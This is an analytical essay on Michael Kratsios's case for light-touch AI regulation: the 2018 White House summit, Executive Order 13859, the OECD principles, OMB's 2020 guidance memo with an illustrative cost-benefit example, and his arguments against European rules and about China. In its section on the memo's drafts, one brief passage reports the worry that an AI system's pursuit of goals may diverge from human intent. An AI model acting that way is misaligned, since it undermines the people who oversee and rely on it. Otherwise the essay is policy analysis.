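# Michael Kratsios's case for light-touch AI regulation and his criticism of European rules

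## How Kratsios's position took shape, 2018 to 2019

Michael Kratsios is an American technology official who made the first Trump administration's case for regulating artificial intelligence (AI) sparingly and has directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) since March 2025. He earned a politics degree at Princeton, then worked for the investor Peter Thiel, first at Clarium Capital and later as a principal at Thiel Capital and Thiel's chief of staff. He joined the White House in March 2017 as deputy chief technology officer. In August 2019 the Senate confirmed him as Chief Technology Officer of the United States (US CTO), the fourth person to hold the post according to the Milken Institute's *AI's Horizon* (2025). He was also the Pentagon's acting head of research from July 2020 to January 2021.

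Kratsios thought government should apply existing law first and write new rules for AI only where someone had demonstrated a specific risk, an approach he called "light touch". He developed this position mostly in speeches between the spring of 2018 and the autumn of 2019, when people were discussing applications such as driverless cars, drones and diagnostic software.

### Powers and terms

Neither of Kratsios's White House posts gave him authority over companies. Congress created OSTP in 1976 to advise the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2020) describes its main work as giving advice, coordinating federal research programs and helping with the research budget, on an appropriation of about $5.5 million a year. The US CTO, who works within OSTP, can convene executives, draft policy for the president to sign and lead delegations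 abroad. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has more leverage because it reviews major federal regulations and can instruct agencies on how to approach them. Only Congress, or an agency it has empowered, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for medical devices, can make binding rules for companies.

Such agencies can require a license, a test or an approval before a product reaches the public, or they can wait and respond to injury with fines, recalls and lawsuits. Most industries are subject to some of both. A precautionary approach relies heavily on requirements before release, restricting a technology until its makers show that it is safe enough. Kratsios instead put the burden of proof on whoever wanted the restriction.

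In 2018, Kratsios opposed preemptive regulation, meaning rules that a government imposes before a technology is in use or has done harm. This is different from federal preemption, the constitutional doctrine under which national law overrides state law. A person can oppose preemptive regulation and favor federal preemption without contradiction.

### The summit of May 2018

Kratsios first presented his position to a large audience on May 10, 2018, when he hosted a White House summit on AI for American industry. Bloomberg counted more than 40 companies, including Google, Facebook, Goldman Sachs and Boeing; Purdue University's *White House artificial intelligence summit includes Purdue expert* (2018) put the number at 38. Bloomberg, which had a copy of his remarks, paraphrased him as telling the companies they would have the greatest possible latitude to develop AI. In the text in the White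 House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Summary of the 2018 White House Summit on AI for American Industry* (2018), he promised that "to the greatest degree possible" the government would let scientists and technologists develop their inventions freely.

Kratsios also said that day that America "will not hamstring American potential on the international stage", in a passage about a meeting of the G7 group of rich democracies. *Tech leaders push for more White House focus on AI*, an Associated Press report (O'Brien, 2018), applied the much-repeated word "hamstring" to companies, reporting that he called for limits on regulation that could "hamstring" them. Later in the speech he refused "international commitments rooted in fear" of worst cases, so from the start he was partly resisting an agreement with other governments.

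In the speech, Kratsios argued that "command-control policies" would never keep up with researchers and that barriers to innovation would only make "the future move overseas". He gave the example of drones that deliver medicine in Africa, saying that "what saves lives in Rwanda is banned in Raleigh". Most of AI's benefits and challenges were still unknown, he said, but "that fact is no excuse for preemptive government intervention".

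The drone case is the best of these as evidence because it concerns an actual rule with an identifiable drawback, although that rule governed aviation, not AI. The administration's remedy amounted to a supervised trial. Trump had signed a memorandum the previous October letting states and localities run drone operations that federal regulations otherwise prohibited. The argument from ignorance is weaker, because an advocate of precaution starts from the same premise, that nobody knows what the technology will do, and concludes that it should go slowly. The two positions differ on whether early mistakes would be small and reversible, and Kratsios offered little on that question beyond a promise not to go about "conquering imaginary beasts".

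The administration did not reject all regulation. Under the removal of barriers, its summit document listed the FDA's approval a month earlier of the first AI-based diagnostic device, which detects an eye disease caused by diabetes. That approval was itself a check before sale. The administration's working position, then, was to keep existing checks, make them easier to pass and add none specifically for AI. Bloomberg noted that the Obama administration had also warned against a rush to regulate AI, but had asked for assurances that systems would operate "safely and securely".

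### The telephone and the airplane

Kratsios supported his case with history. "We didn't cut the lines before Alexander Graham Bell made the first telephone call," he said, and "we didn't regulate flight before the Wright Brothers took off at Kitty Hawk." Both statements are true, but their implications are less clear, since the United States later regulated both industries, for quite different reasons.

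The Wrights flew in 1903. President Calvin Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on May 20, 1926, and the first regulations followed on the last day of that year. Aircraft in interstate or foreign commerce needed a license and an identification number, pilots and mechanics needed licenses, and failure to apply carried a $500 fine, according to *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, published by the FAA, today's federal aviation regulator. Much of the pressure for regulation came from the industry, whose leaders believed the airplane "could not reach its full commercial potential without federal action" (FAA, 2012). Airlines faced a skeptical public and lacked liability insurance, airports and marked airways, while Europe was ahead in passenger and cargo traffic (Downs, *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*). Herbert Hoover, then secretary of commerce, called aviation the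 only industry that favored its own regulation, which Downs considers not quite accurate.

This history partly supports Kratsios, because the rules came after two decades of experience and Downs describes the act as brief and permissive enough to suit a fast-growing field. But it does not show that regulation and growth conflict, since aviation investors thought the absence of federal rules was holding them back. It is also hard to say how much licensing itself contributed to aviation's growth. Congress had begun subsidizing private airmail routes in 1925, engines were improving, and the same act committed the government to building and running navigation beacons.

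The aviation comparison depends on how far AI had developed by 2018. AI was already in use by the time of the summit. The FDA had cleared an AI product for clinical use, and the Department of Transportation had issued guidance for bringing driverless cars onto public roads. Kratsios said AI remained "in its infancy" and would take decades to develop, as the earlier inventions had. If he was right, AI was comparable to aviation in 1903, when the Wright brothers first flew, but if it was already a commercial product that the public had reason to distrust, it was closer to aviation in 1926, when Congress passed the Air Commerce Act to regulate the industry.

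The telephone raised concerns about market power and hardly any about safety. Bell made the first telephone call in 1876. In 1902 only one state had an agency with authority over telephone companies; by 1913, 39 did. Congress gave the Interstate Commerce Commission power over interstate telephone rates in 1910, and in 1913 AT&T, under threat of an antitrust breakup, made the promises known as the Kingsbury Commitment. These included selling its stake in the telegraph company Western Union and no longer buying competing telephone companies when the commission objected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*. The federal government took over the whole telephone system for a year from July 31, 1918, which Janson and Yoo partly blame for AT&T's return to dominance.

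The AT&T story is more useful to an opponent of regulation than the Kitty Hawk one, because AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, came to see that regulation could protect his company by keeping rivals out. But it also supports the case for regulation. The states and Congress stepped in only once the industry had begun to consolidate, and breaking up a network that everyone depends on is much harder than shaping one early.

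### Reactions in 2018

Critics of the summit at the time mostly complained that the government had acted late, and said little about the promise of latitude. Robert Seamans, an economist in the Obama White House who had moved to New York University, told O'Brien that AI had been "a huge missed opportunity up until this point". John Holdren, Obama's science adviser, linked the delay to wider doubts about the administration's commitment to technology, and pointed out that more than 15 months into his term Trump had not nominated anyone to lead OSTP. The Senate confirmed a director, Kelvin Droegemeier, in January 2019. Dean Garfield, head of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members included Google and Amazon, called the new attention "better late than never" and was optimistic about the plans to ease rules on drones and self-driving cars.

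Seamans did not want a centralized approach either, but he wanted officials to discuss the effects on consumers and on workers whose jobs were disappearing. He also wanted them to help startups participate, so that a few large companies would not end up controlling the technology and its data. Kratsios had addressed job losses in his speech, in terms that fit awkwardly with the rest of it. He said some displacement was inevitable and "we can't sit idle hoping eventually the market will sort it out." On employment, at least, he accepted that government should prepare for a harm that was still largely a forecast, with grants for technical education and support for apprenticeships.

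He announced one new institution that day, a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence made up of senior federal research officials, which addressed the charge of disorganization. It was to coordinate research spending and open up government data, and it had no regulatory role.

### Executive Order 13859

Trump signed *Executive Order 13859* on February 11, 2019, launching the administration's American AI Initiative. Kratsios later described its five pillars as investment in research, access to federal data and computing, removal of barriers to innovation, worker training, and an international environment favorable to American AI. The order also made it policy to foster public trust and protect civil liberties and privacy, on the grounds that the country would not otherwise realize AI's full potential. By that reasoning, regulation could help AI adoption, much as the airlines had thought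 it would help theirs in 1926.

Section 6 dealt with regulation. Trump directed the head of OMB, working with the director of OSTP and two White House councils, to issue a memorandum to all agencies within 180 days, after publishing a draft for public comment. The memorandum was to guide regulatory and non-regulatory approaches to AI and consider ways to reduce barriers to its use. Agencies with regulatory powers would then have another 180 days to review their authorities and send OMB plans for achieving consistency with the memorandum. Another clause gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards laboratory, 180 days to plan federal involvement in technical standards for reliable and trustworthy systems.

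This was how an adviser's opinion could reach the people who write rules, but the order left each agency's legal authority unchanged, created no rights enforceable in court, and depended on money appropriated by Congress. It defined artificial intelligence as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", which works for a budget exercise but doesn't help a regulator decide which products the guidance covers.

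### The OECD AI Principles

Three months later, Kratsios went to Paris to commit the United States to the general kind of international text he had seemed to warn against. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles on May 22, 2019. Its 36 members and six other countries backed them. The five principles, which MIT Technology Review listed in full, call for AI that benefits people and the planet; respects the rule of law, human rights and democratic values; is transparent enough for people to challenge its results; works securely throughout its life; and has someone accountable for it. A second set of recommendations asks governments to fund research, adopt policies that favor innovation, prepare workers and cooperate.

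The administration disliked multilateral commitments but signed the OECD's AI principles. It helped that the principles, which VentureBeat described that week, were not legally binding. The OECD, which does not include China, also suited Washington as a venue. In *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles*, Fiona Alexander (2019), the Commerce Department official responsible for international affairs at its telecommunications agency, wrote that OECD members share democratic values and a commitment to innovation, and that the United States could go on promoting "a pro-innovation agenda" there.

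Europe was probably another reason. The blogger Dissent (2019), in *A.I. and Privacy Concerns Get White House to Embrace Global Cooperation*, quoted a *New York Times* report by Steve Lohr that the administration had "abandoned its hands-off approach" in September 2018 and begun working closely with the OECD. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, summarized the newspaper as reporting that countries were copying the European Union's data protection law and that an observer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought Europe was claiming to define the global rules. If the administration had stayed out, it would have left others to draft the rules.

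Kratsios's speech in Paris suggests that "abandoned" is too strong a word. LittleSis' *Referenced in g7 oecd talk Executive Order 13859*, an entry in a public database on powerful people, reproduces the speech. He described the recommendations as calling for "flexible, light touch policy environments" and warned that a rush to "onerous and duplicative regulations" would hand the advantage to authoritarian governments. He developed this theme at length later in the year. He also said that policy should rest on "facts and clear evidence" instead of fear, and that governments could collect such evidence only by letting people innovate first.

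This argument is more careful than the one from ignorance. Its premise is that the knowledge needed for good rules comes from use, and it is persuasive for faults that appear early and can be corrected. It does not establish that unrestricted use is the only source of that knowledge, since clinical trials and the administration's own drone program produce evidence under restriction. It also fits awkwardly with the OECD principles Kratsios was endorsing. He cautioned against "speculating too much on perceived harms", but under the fourth principle, "potential risks should be continually assessed and managed".

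The text was general enough to support both readings. Pressman and Lashinsky (2019), in *Data Sheet—Trump's Smart Move on Artificial Intelligence*, a *Fortune* newsletter, called the principles "mostly fluffy stuff" but thought joining was clearly better than staying out, and credited the decision to Kratsios's influence. Marc Rotenberg, president of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), had commended the administration for supporting the process but also wanted democratic countries to set "red lines for certain AI applications", according to EPIC's *OECD Announces AI Principles, 42 Nations Endorse*. The G20, which unlike the OECD includes China, adopted principles drawn from the OECD's in June 2019, and the OECD revised its own in 2024.

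### Public money and light rules

Kratsios favored light regulation but still saw an active role for government in AI. On September 10, 2019, a few weeks into his term as US CTO, he announced in *Remarks By Michael Kratsios, U.S. CTO, at Center for Data Innovation Forum* (Kratsios, 2019) that the administration had identified nearly $1 billion for AI research outside defense in its budget for fiscal year 2020. It was the first time the government had reported such spending agency by agency. He put visible defense programs at nearly another $1 billion, and said that in 2016 the government had spent a total of $1 billion on AI research, including defense.

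The increase is likely real, but its size is uncertain. This was the first agency-by-agency count, so there is no comparable earlier figure. The administration's numbers had also varied. At the 2018 summit, Kratsios said the government had spent "billions" on unclassified AI research in 2017 alone, which is consistent with the later numbers only if the earlier ones included a good deal of related work. Finally, the budget was a proposal, and Congress decides what agencies receive.

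In the speech, Kratsios described a division of labor in which government would pay for basic research, release data, train workers and help to write technical standards, while private companies would decide what to build, without government "picking and choosing winners". NIST had delivered its standards plan in August, on schedule. The regulatory guidance was due by the same date, but Kratsios could only say "we're developing" it, and OMB did not publish a draft until January 2020.

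## The 2020 memorandum telling agencies how to regulate AI

OMB published the draft memo on January 7, 2020, during CES, the consumer electronics show in Las Vegas. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2020) called the announcement "highly orchestrated". Kratsios briefed reporters the day before, published an article with Bloomberg the same day and spoke at the show the day after.

In *AI That Reflects American Values* (Kratsios, 2020), he acknowledged growing concern about data privacy, big technology companies and authoritarian uses of technology. He asked whether people had to choose between embracing AI and "following our moral compass", and answered, "That's a false choice." In 2018 he had promised not to conquer imaginary beasts, but he now accepted that the worries deserved an answer and offered the draft's ten principles as one. The "false choice" line is easy to defend for the uses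 he mentioned, such as personalized cancer treatment and disaster rescue. It is less help to an agency facing a product that works well for most patients and badly for a few, because officials then need a way to weigh one interest against another.

At CES he talked more about the harm rules can do. "If we're too heavy-handed with artificial intelligence, we end up stifling entire industries," he said, according to Polit's report for the government technology site MeriTalk. He called fairness "critical" and said Washington should not start "blindly putting out new rules" without consulting the public. He also warned that rules written now might not fit the technology in a few years. That is a good argument against prescribing how engineers build a system, but a weaker one against setting a maximum error rate, which can still apply after several generations of software.

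### How an agency was to decide

Russell Vought, the director of OMB, signed the final memo, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020), on November 17, 2020, 21 months after Executive Order 13859 called for it and 15 months after the deadline. It covered AI that private companies develop and use, but not the government's own AI, such as the facial recognition that police use. Vought's instructions to agencies amount to a procedure, though he did not number the steps.

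An agency first identifies the problem it wants to solve and checks whether existing federal, state or local law deals with it, or whether private parties might. If a gap remains, the agency has to show a clear public need for a federal rule, such as a market failure (for example, buyers knowing far less than sellers), confusion about what existing rules require, or a threat to privacy or civil liberties.

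The agency then compares the possible approaches. It estimates the benefits and costs of each in dollars and in physical units such as accidents avoided, and describes in words whatever it cannot quantify. The analysis must compare the AI with the system it would replace. If the AI lowers the overall risk, Vought wrote, "any relevant regulations presumably should permit that application."

The agency also has to consider alternatives to a rule, such as publishing guidance, running a pilot program that exempts companies from some requirements, or relying on voluntary standards and frameworks. If it regulates, it should specify the performance it wants and leave the design to the company. How strict the rule is should depend on the risk. Disclosure or consumer education may be enough for minor risks, but for serious ones the agency should consider back-up systems and "capability control methods",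 meaning limits on what a system can do when it fails.

Much of this was ordinary practice. Federal agencies had worked under a similar cost-benefit order, Executive Order 12866, since 1993, and Vought said that many AI applications raised no new issues. Notably, though, many of the steps could end without a rule. An agency had to justify regulating at each of them but did not have to make a comparable case for doing nothing. This put into practice Kratsios's view that the burden of proof belongs to whoever wants the restriction.

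Three of the ten principles concern how agencies make rules: public participation, scientific integrity, and coordination between agencies. Another three, risk assessment, benefits and costs, and flexibility, concern whether to have a rule and how strict to make it. The other four, public trust, fairness, disclosure, and safety and security, describe what people should be able to expect of AI. Vought did not rank the principles but told agencies to weigh them case by case "to optimize net benefits", so agencies would in effect use a cost-benefit test to settle a conflict between, for example, disclosure and flexibility.

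The memorandum told agencies to consider whether an AI application discriminates, and whether it discriminates less than the people or process it replaces. This comparison is reasonable for a lender whose loan officers are biased, but software can be fairer than they are and still break discrimination law.

### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to sell software that looks for tumors in chest scans. The numbers here are invented. Every 10,000 scans contain 200 tumors. Doctors miss 30 of them and the software misses 20, and both raise the same number of false alarms.

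On these figures, the software prevents ten missed tumors per 10,000 scans, so the agency should presumably allow it. A rule allowing it no more than five misses would be an example of the "impossibly high standard" that Vought told agencies to avoid, because it would keep the software off the market and leave patients relying on doctors, who miss 30.

But the software and the doctors may make different mistakes. Suppose the doctors mostly miss slow-growing tumors, which the next scan will usually catch, while the software tends to miss a fast-growing kind. Suppose also that half the patients with a missed fast-growing tumor die because of the delay, compared with one in 20 of those with a missed slow-growing one.

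| Per 10,000 scans (invented numbers) | Doctors | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing tumors missed | 3 | 8 |
| Slow-growing tumors missed | 27 | 12 |
| All tumors missed | 30 | 20 |
| Expected deaths from missed tumors | 2.85 | 4.6 |

The software now misses a third fewer tumors, but more patients die. Vought anticipated this problem and told agencies to ask whether AI would "change the type of errors" a system makes. His method gives the right answer here if someone has tracked which tumors the software and the doctors each missed and what happened to the patients. Agencies could also use it to find a remedy short of a ban, such as a second reading by a doctor, which would catch many of the fast-growing tumors.

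The method is much less help with a kind of failure that has never happened. A faulty update, for example, could cause thousands of copies of a program to start making the same mistake at once, which would not happen with thousands of doctors. If we ignore the difference in severity and assume that hospitals run a million scans a year, the software prevents 1,000 missed tumors annually. If a bad update would cause 5,000 extra misses before anyone noticed, the software is worth having only if such updates happen less than once every five years. An agency can't estimate that rate from the doctors' record, and the software has no record yet. The agency would therefore have to guess, and it would approve the software if it guessed one bad update in 50 years but not if it guessed one in two years.

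Where no comparison was available, agencies were to evaluate the risks and costs of not using the system. This is sensible, but it accounts only for the harm from delay and doesn't help agencies estimate the size of the new danger. Vought did leave some room for caution by telling agencies to identify risks that present "the possibility of unacceptable harm", which he listed separately from harms whose expected costs exceed their expected benefits. An agency could have relied on those words to guard against a rare disaster without calculating its odds. But he did not define "unacceptable", and under the same principle he warned against "unnecessarily precautionary approaches".

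### What changed between the draft and the final memo

OMB announced the draft in a Federal Register notice, *Request for Comments on a Draft Memorandum* (2020), and took comments until March 13. In the draft, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Vought (2020) expressly excluded "strong" or "general" AI, which he described as AI that might be conscious, could match or outperform people across many fields, or could improve its own general abilities to human level or beyond. He called these applications "more theoretical".

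The final memo lacks that sentence but still focuses on narrow AI, which performs specialized tasks, so the change is smaller than it looks. Vought no longer told agencies to leave general AI aside, but he gave them no guidance on it either. His original description also lumped consciousness together with the ability to do many kinds of work and the ability to improve itself. Consciousness has little to do with either ability, and a regulator could have good reason to care about both without taking a view on whether a system is conscious.

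Neither the draft nor the final version dealt with general AI, but in the appendix to each, Vought raised a worry that researchers often associate with it. He wrote that an AI system's pursuit of its goals "may diverge from the underlying or original human intent" and so harm safety or civil liberties, among other things. He argued that existing methods remain useful because people who delegate decisions to other people run some of the same risks. In the final version he added that some kinds of AI "may present new demands on existing risk frameworks", but he did not say what those demands were. None of the steps that agencies were to follow tests for a divergence from human intent.

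Other edits made the memo more favorable to regulation. Vought now acknowledged that "narrowly tailored and evidence-based regulations" aimed at specific risks could help American companies stay competitive. He added public health, safety and security to the list of things AI might endanger, and said that a rule that reduces accidents can build public trust and so help an industry grow.

He also made new rules harder to justify. The final memo adds a presumption in favor of any AI that lowers overall risk and a requirement that an agency state a clear public need. It expands the warning against precaution to include the danger to America's position as global leader in AI. On balance, the final version gives an agency better arguments for a narrow safety rule but requires a stronger case for anything broader.

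### How binding the memo was

At the briefing before the launch, Kratsios's deputy Lynne Parker went through the principles. According to Multichannel News' *CES 2020* (2020), agencies such as the Department of Transportation and the FDA "must abide by" these principles and would have to show the White House that any proposed rule followed them.

The memo is loosely worded. It applies "to the extent permitted by law", and most of its instructions tell agencies what they "should" do or "consider". Vought used "must" for a few points, including that agencies must avoid a precautionary approach and actions that "needlessly hamper" innovation. The second requirement is a weak limit, because an agency that wants a rule usually thinks it is needed. The pressure to follow the memo came from OMB's review of significant rules, in which its staff could hold up a rule that ignored the memo.

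Multichannel News reported that the draft memo did not bind independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission, although a White House official expected them to follow it voluntarily. Vought addressed the final memo to independent agencies as well, but at the time OMB did not review their rules the way it reviewed those of cabinet departments.

When the final version came out, Kratsios said the United States was "taking the lead to set the regulatory rules of the road", according to FedScoop's *‘Avoid a precautionary approach’ when regulating AI applications, OMB tells agencies* (2020). The memo gave instructions to officials who might write rules for companies, but it contained no such rules itself.

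Vought also wrote that agencies could "in some circumstances" use their powers against "inconsistent, burdensome, and duplicative State laws" that stood in the way of a national market. Where a uniform national standard was not essential, they should consider not regulating. These two pieces of advice are in tension, because an agency generally needs a federal rule of its own, or a clear grant of power from Congress, to displace a state law. If it doesn't regulate, the states can. Trump addressed the problem again in 2025 with a separate order on state AI laws.

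### Critics and supporters

Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, argued in a letter to Kratsios that the draft principles were so vague they could lead to more local regulation, harming both industry and innovation. In the letter, which his office published as *Bennet Criticizes Trump Administration’s Lack of Seriousness to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2020), he called the principles "little more than gauzy generalities" and said they would invite endless legal challenges from industry while giving the White House "an effective veto" over any agency's proposal.

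The complaints about vagueness and a veto are compatible, because the vaguer a standard is, the more its meaning depends on whoever applies it. A flood of lawsuits is harder to foresee, since the order behind the memo gave companies no rights they could enforce in court, although they could still have cited the memo when challenging a rule on other grounds.

Bennet also complained that the draft had only passing references to privacy, a cursory discussion of civil rights, and nothing in its principles about working with allies. He was right that the ten principles left out work with allies, but a later part of the draft did tell agencies to hold talks with other countries on consistent approaches. Vought expanded that passage in the final memo, asking agencies to consider the international frameworks that the United States had already joined.

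Much of Bennet's letter was about funding and skilled workers. He wrote that the administration's 2020 budget proposed billions in cuts to the National Science Foundation, and that the administration had doubled the rate at which it denied visas for highly skilled workers. These criticisms suggest that the administration was neglecting the research and training that Kratsios assigned to government, though they do not show that light regulation was wrong.

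The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favored the memo, shared some of these doubts. Its *White House AI Principles a Boon for American Innovation* (2020) praised the draft for its "humility" about what government could manage and welcomed the paragraph on state laws, citing California's privacy act as harmful. But the foundation thought voluntary standards and sector-specific frameworks carried a significant risk of capture, with companies in effect writing the terms of their own supervision. It preferred pilot programs, in which an agency watches a new product in use and writes standards in response. It also wanted the White House to hire more technical talent instead of treating the government's weakness as a reason to let industry lead.

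The final memo partly addressed the worry about capture by requiring agencies that relied on private standards to ensure that those standards did not entrench established companies or raise barriers to new ones. Vought added nothing comparable on hiring.

Commentary from the Brookings Institution was more mixed. *New White House AI principles reach beyond economic and security considerations* credited the draft with calling for public engagement, non-discrimination and transparency as well as promoting innovation. *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* judged the final version "reasoned" and its scope reasonable, but saw "real causes for concern" about its long-term effect on regulation.

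### What the agencies did

The final memo gave agencies with regulatory powers until May 17, 2021 to send OMB a plan and post it on their websites. Each plan had to list the laws that let the agency regulate AI, the information on AI that it collected from companies, the existing rules that hindered AI, and any new rules it was considering. The deadline fell almost four months into Joe Biden's presidency, and the law firm Wiley had observed in *New Guidance on AI Regulations as Federal Agencies Plan Transition* (2020) that it pushed the planning into a new administration.

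*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) found that, of 41 agencies that probably had to file a plan, five had posted one by the autumn of 2022, some 18 months after the deadline. They were the Departments of Energy, Health and Human Services, and Veterans Affairs, the Environmental Protection Agency, and the Agency for International Development. The three Stanford researchers had checked the web address that OMB prescribed, each agency's site and the publications on AI.gov, and had also run web searches.

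Even that number overstates compliance. In *M-21-06*, posted in August 2021, the Energy Department wrote only that it "has no information in response". The Agency for International Development named no relevant laws and no planned rules. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, gave a detailed response, listing 11 statutes, 12 priority uses of AI, ten regulatory barriers and four planned regulatory actions. The Department of Transportation posted nothing, although it oversees drones and driverless cars, two of the technologies that Kratsios most often used to make his case.

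The figure of 41 is an estimate. The executive order applied only to agencies that the leaders of the Select Committee on AI were to identify, and OMB did not list them in the memo. Lawrence and colleagues asked a member of the committee and got no answer, so they counted the cabinet-level agencies, 19 independent regulators and the Agency for International Development. Some of these may not have had to file a plan, and others may have sent one to OMB without posting it, though the memo required both. The researchers blamed the missing plans on vague instructions and a shortage of staff, expertise and committed leadership. They did not examine whether agencies applied the ten principles when writing rules, so the memo may have had more influence than the missing plans suggest.

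In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, was still pressing the matter. Its report *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* told 12 agencies to fully carry out their outstanding AI requirements, such as planning for their regulatory authority over AI. By then, OMB had shifted its attention toward the government's own AI. Two memos it issued in 2025, which Brookings compared with their predecessors, cover how agencies use and buy AI, which Vought had left out of M-21-06.

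## Kratsios's case against European rules and his argument about China, 2019 to 2021

Vought wrote the memo for American agencies. Kratsios also wanted to persuade foreign governments, and with them he relied on a different argument, that heavy regulation in democracies would help China.

### The Lisbon speech

On November 7, 2019, Kratsios spoke at Web Summit in Lisbon, one of Europe's largest technology conferences. He began with the values that America and Europe share and said that staying true to them did not require "preemptive, overly-burdensome, and innovation-killing regulations", according to MeriTalk (2019). He also rejected the "false dichotomy" between enjoying new technology and following a moral compass, a line he used again when OMB published the draft memo.

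In the extracts printed by Verdict, Kratsios then said that China's government had built "an advanced authoritarian state by twisting technology", using it to censor the internet and to imprison dissidents and minorities such as the Uyghurs. He said that if democracies did not act, Chinese control of technology would undermine the freedoms of "all citizens of the world".

His main example was Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. He said Chinese law compels every Chinese company to cooperate with the security services wherever it operates. He also cited news reports that data went from the African Union's headquarters to servers in Shanghai every night for five years after Huawei installed equipment there. A Huawei spokesman called his allegations "hypocritical and manifestly false" and said that the African Union's own staff ran the system, that Huawei had no access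 to the data, and that the union's leaders had rejected the claim.

The point about Chinese law is the stronger of the two because it does not depend on what happened at the African Union. It is also precautionary. Kratsios wanted allies to keep Huawei out of 5G, the new generation of mobile networks, because of what Beijing could demand of the company later. He compared the decision to China's admission to the World Trade Organization in 2001. Western leaders had expected China to liberalize, but he said it "stole our intellectual property" instead. Germany, however, had announced that it would not ban Huawei preemptively.

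For phone networks, Washington wanted restrictions in advance and Berlin did not. Kratsios could defend being more cautious about phone networks than about AI, since a hostile government's access to a national network might do severe damage that is hard to undo, and most AI products could not. But he was then accepting precaution where he thought the possible harm was serious enough, and people who wanted rules for AI in hospitals or policing were making the same kind of judgment.

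Business Insider's *One of Trump's top tech advisors hit out at China and Huawei* (2019) described the crowd at the speech as baffled and at times annoyed. The only burst of applause came when someone at the back shouted the name of Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor who exposed American mass surveillance in 2013. Huawei was an invited guest with a booth, a keynote speech and half a dozen other talks, and Snowden also spoke by video. The heckle, though rude, was relevant to the argument that American leadership protects people from surveillance.

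### The appeal of January 2020

When OMB published the draft memo in January 2020, OSTP said in a statement quoted by VentureBeat that "Europe and our allies should avoid heavy handed innovation-killing models" and consider an approach like the American one. Kratsios argued that burdensome regulation hurt competitiveness at a time when authoritarian governments had "no qualms" about using AI to track and imprison their own people. He had met Margrethe Vestager, the European commissioner leading on digital policy, the previous November. He now encouraged the European Union to use the American principles as a framework for the proposals it was preparing.

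When asked why the administration feared overregulation, an official pointed to American cities that had banned facial recognition, and complained that civil servants might break the law by unlocking their government phones. This is a fair criticism of how a city drafted its ban, but a poor illustration of the wider argument, because the authorities' use of facial recognition is a central part of the surveillance that Kratsios condemned in China. There was also evidence of a specific problem, as his test for new rules required. In December, NIST had found that many facial recognition systems falsely identified Asian or African people 10 to 100 times more often than white people.

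### The argument step by step

Across the speech and the January statements, Kratsios argued that America and its allies should regulate AI lightly. He reasoned that the countries that lead in a technology shape the values built into it, that China uses AI for repression and exports its methods, and that heavy rules slow down innovators in the democracies and so make Chinese leadership more likely.

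The claim about leadership is partly right. A company that designs a product decides what data it collects and who can see it, and foreign buyers often accept those choices. But governments can also spread values through rules. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this the "Brussels effect." A company must follow European rules to sell in Europe's large market, and often finds it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to run two versions of its business. Europe had few large internet companies, yet its data protection law, the GDPR, became a model for other countries.

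European officials hoped to do the same with AI. In *Annexes to COM(2020)65* (2020), the text of its white paper on AI, the European Commission promised to "strive to export its values across the world". William Crumpler, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, thought Europe might succeed by default. In CSIS's *Europe's Strategy for AI Regulation*, he wrote that the United States had offered the world only laissez-faire as an alternative to the GDPR, that the appetite for this abroad was "exactly zero", and that the country was about to repeat the mistake with AI. Critics of European rules were still making this complaint in 2026, when ITIF's *Washington Is Ceding the Digital World to Brussels and Beijing* described Kenya as receiving Europe's blueprint for regulating digital markets along with foreign investment, with no American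 official present to offer another.

The limits of the Brussels effect support Kratsios's argument. The effect works on companies that want European customers. It does nothing to restrain the Chinese police, and little to restrain a Chinese supplier selling cameras to a government with no interest in European law. In those cases, it matters whether a competitor from a democratic country has a product as good and as cheap.

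The evidence for his premise about China is uneven. His claims about censorship and the treatment of the Uyghurs were well supported. His evidence for the export of repression was mostly about Huawei, and the accusation there was espionage through network equipment, which differs from selling another government an AI system to watch its citizens. Such sales were a real concern at the time. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Race and the Fate of Transatlantic Relations*, from January 2020, describes AI surveillance as a form of "exportable techno-authoritarianism", though it calls on both the United States and Europe to update their approaches to human rights.

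It is plausible that heavy rules slow innovators, but nobody could measure the effect for AI because Europe did not yet have a general AI law. Supporters of Kratsios's view pointed to the cost of complying with the GDPR. But Carnegie Endowment (2020) researchers wrote that Europe was "punching far below its weight" in AI because of a fragmented digital market, difficulty attracting talent and foreign investment, and a lack of commercial competitiveness. A common European law might even reduce that fragmentation. The Commission noted that Denmark had launched a prototype data ethics seal and Malta a voluntary certification system for AI, and it worried that companies would face a different regime in each country, much as Vought worried about differing rules across American states.

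Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion needs a further step, because opposing Chinese surveillance does not settle how to regulate a Western company that sells hiring software. Cédric O, France's digital affairs minister, drew the opposite conclusion from the same fear. "If you don't want a Chinese model in western countries," he said, according to Rise Networks' *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China*, "then you need to set up some rules". Stanford FSI's *Heal the Transatlantic Technology Policy Rift to Combat China's Digital Authoritarian Model* combines the two positions, calling China's model the real threat to democracies and describing a democratic framework for digital services as "long overdue".

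Kratsios needed to show that a particular rule would slow the democracies enough to matter, and that the lost speed would outweigh the protection. His argument counts against every rule to some degree, including the FDA checks he accepted, and gives no way to tell which rules are worth the delay.

### Objections to the idea of a race

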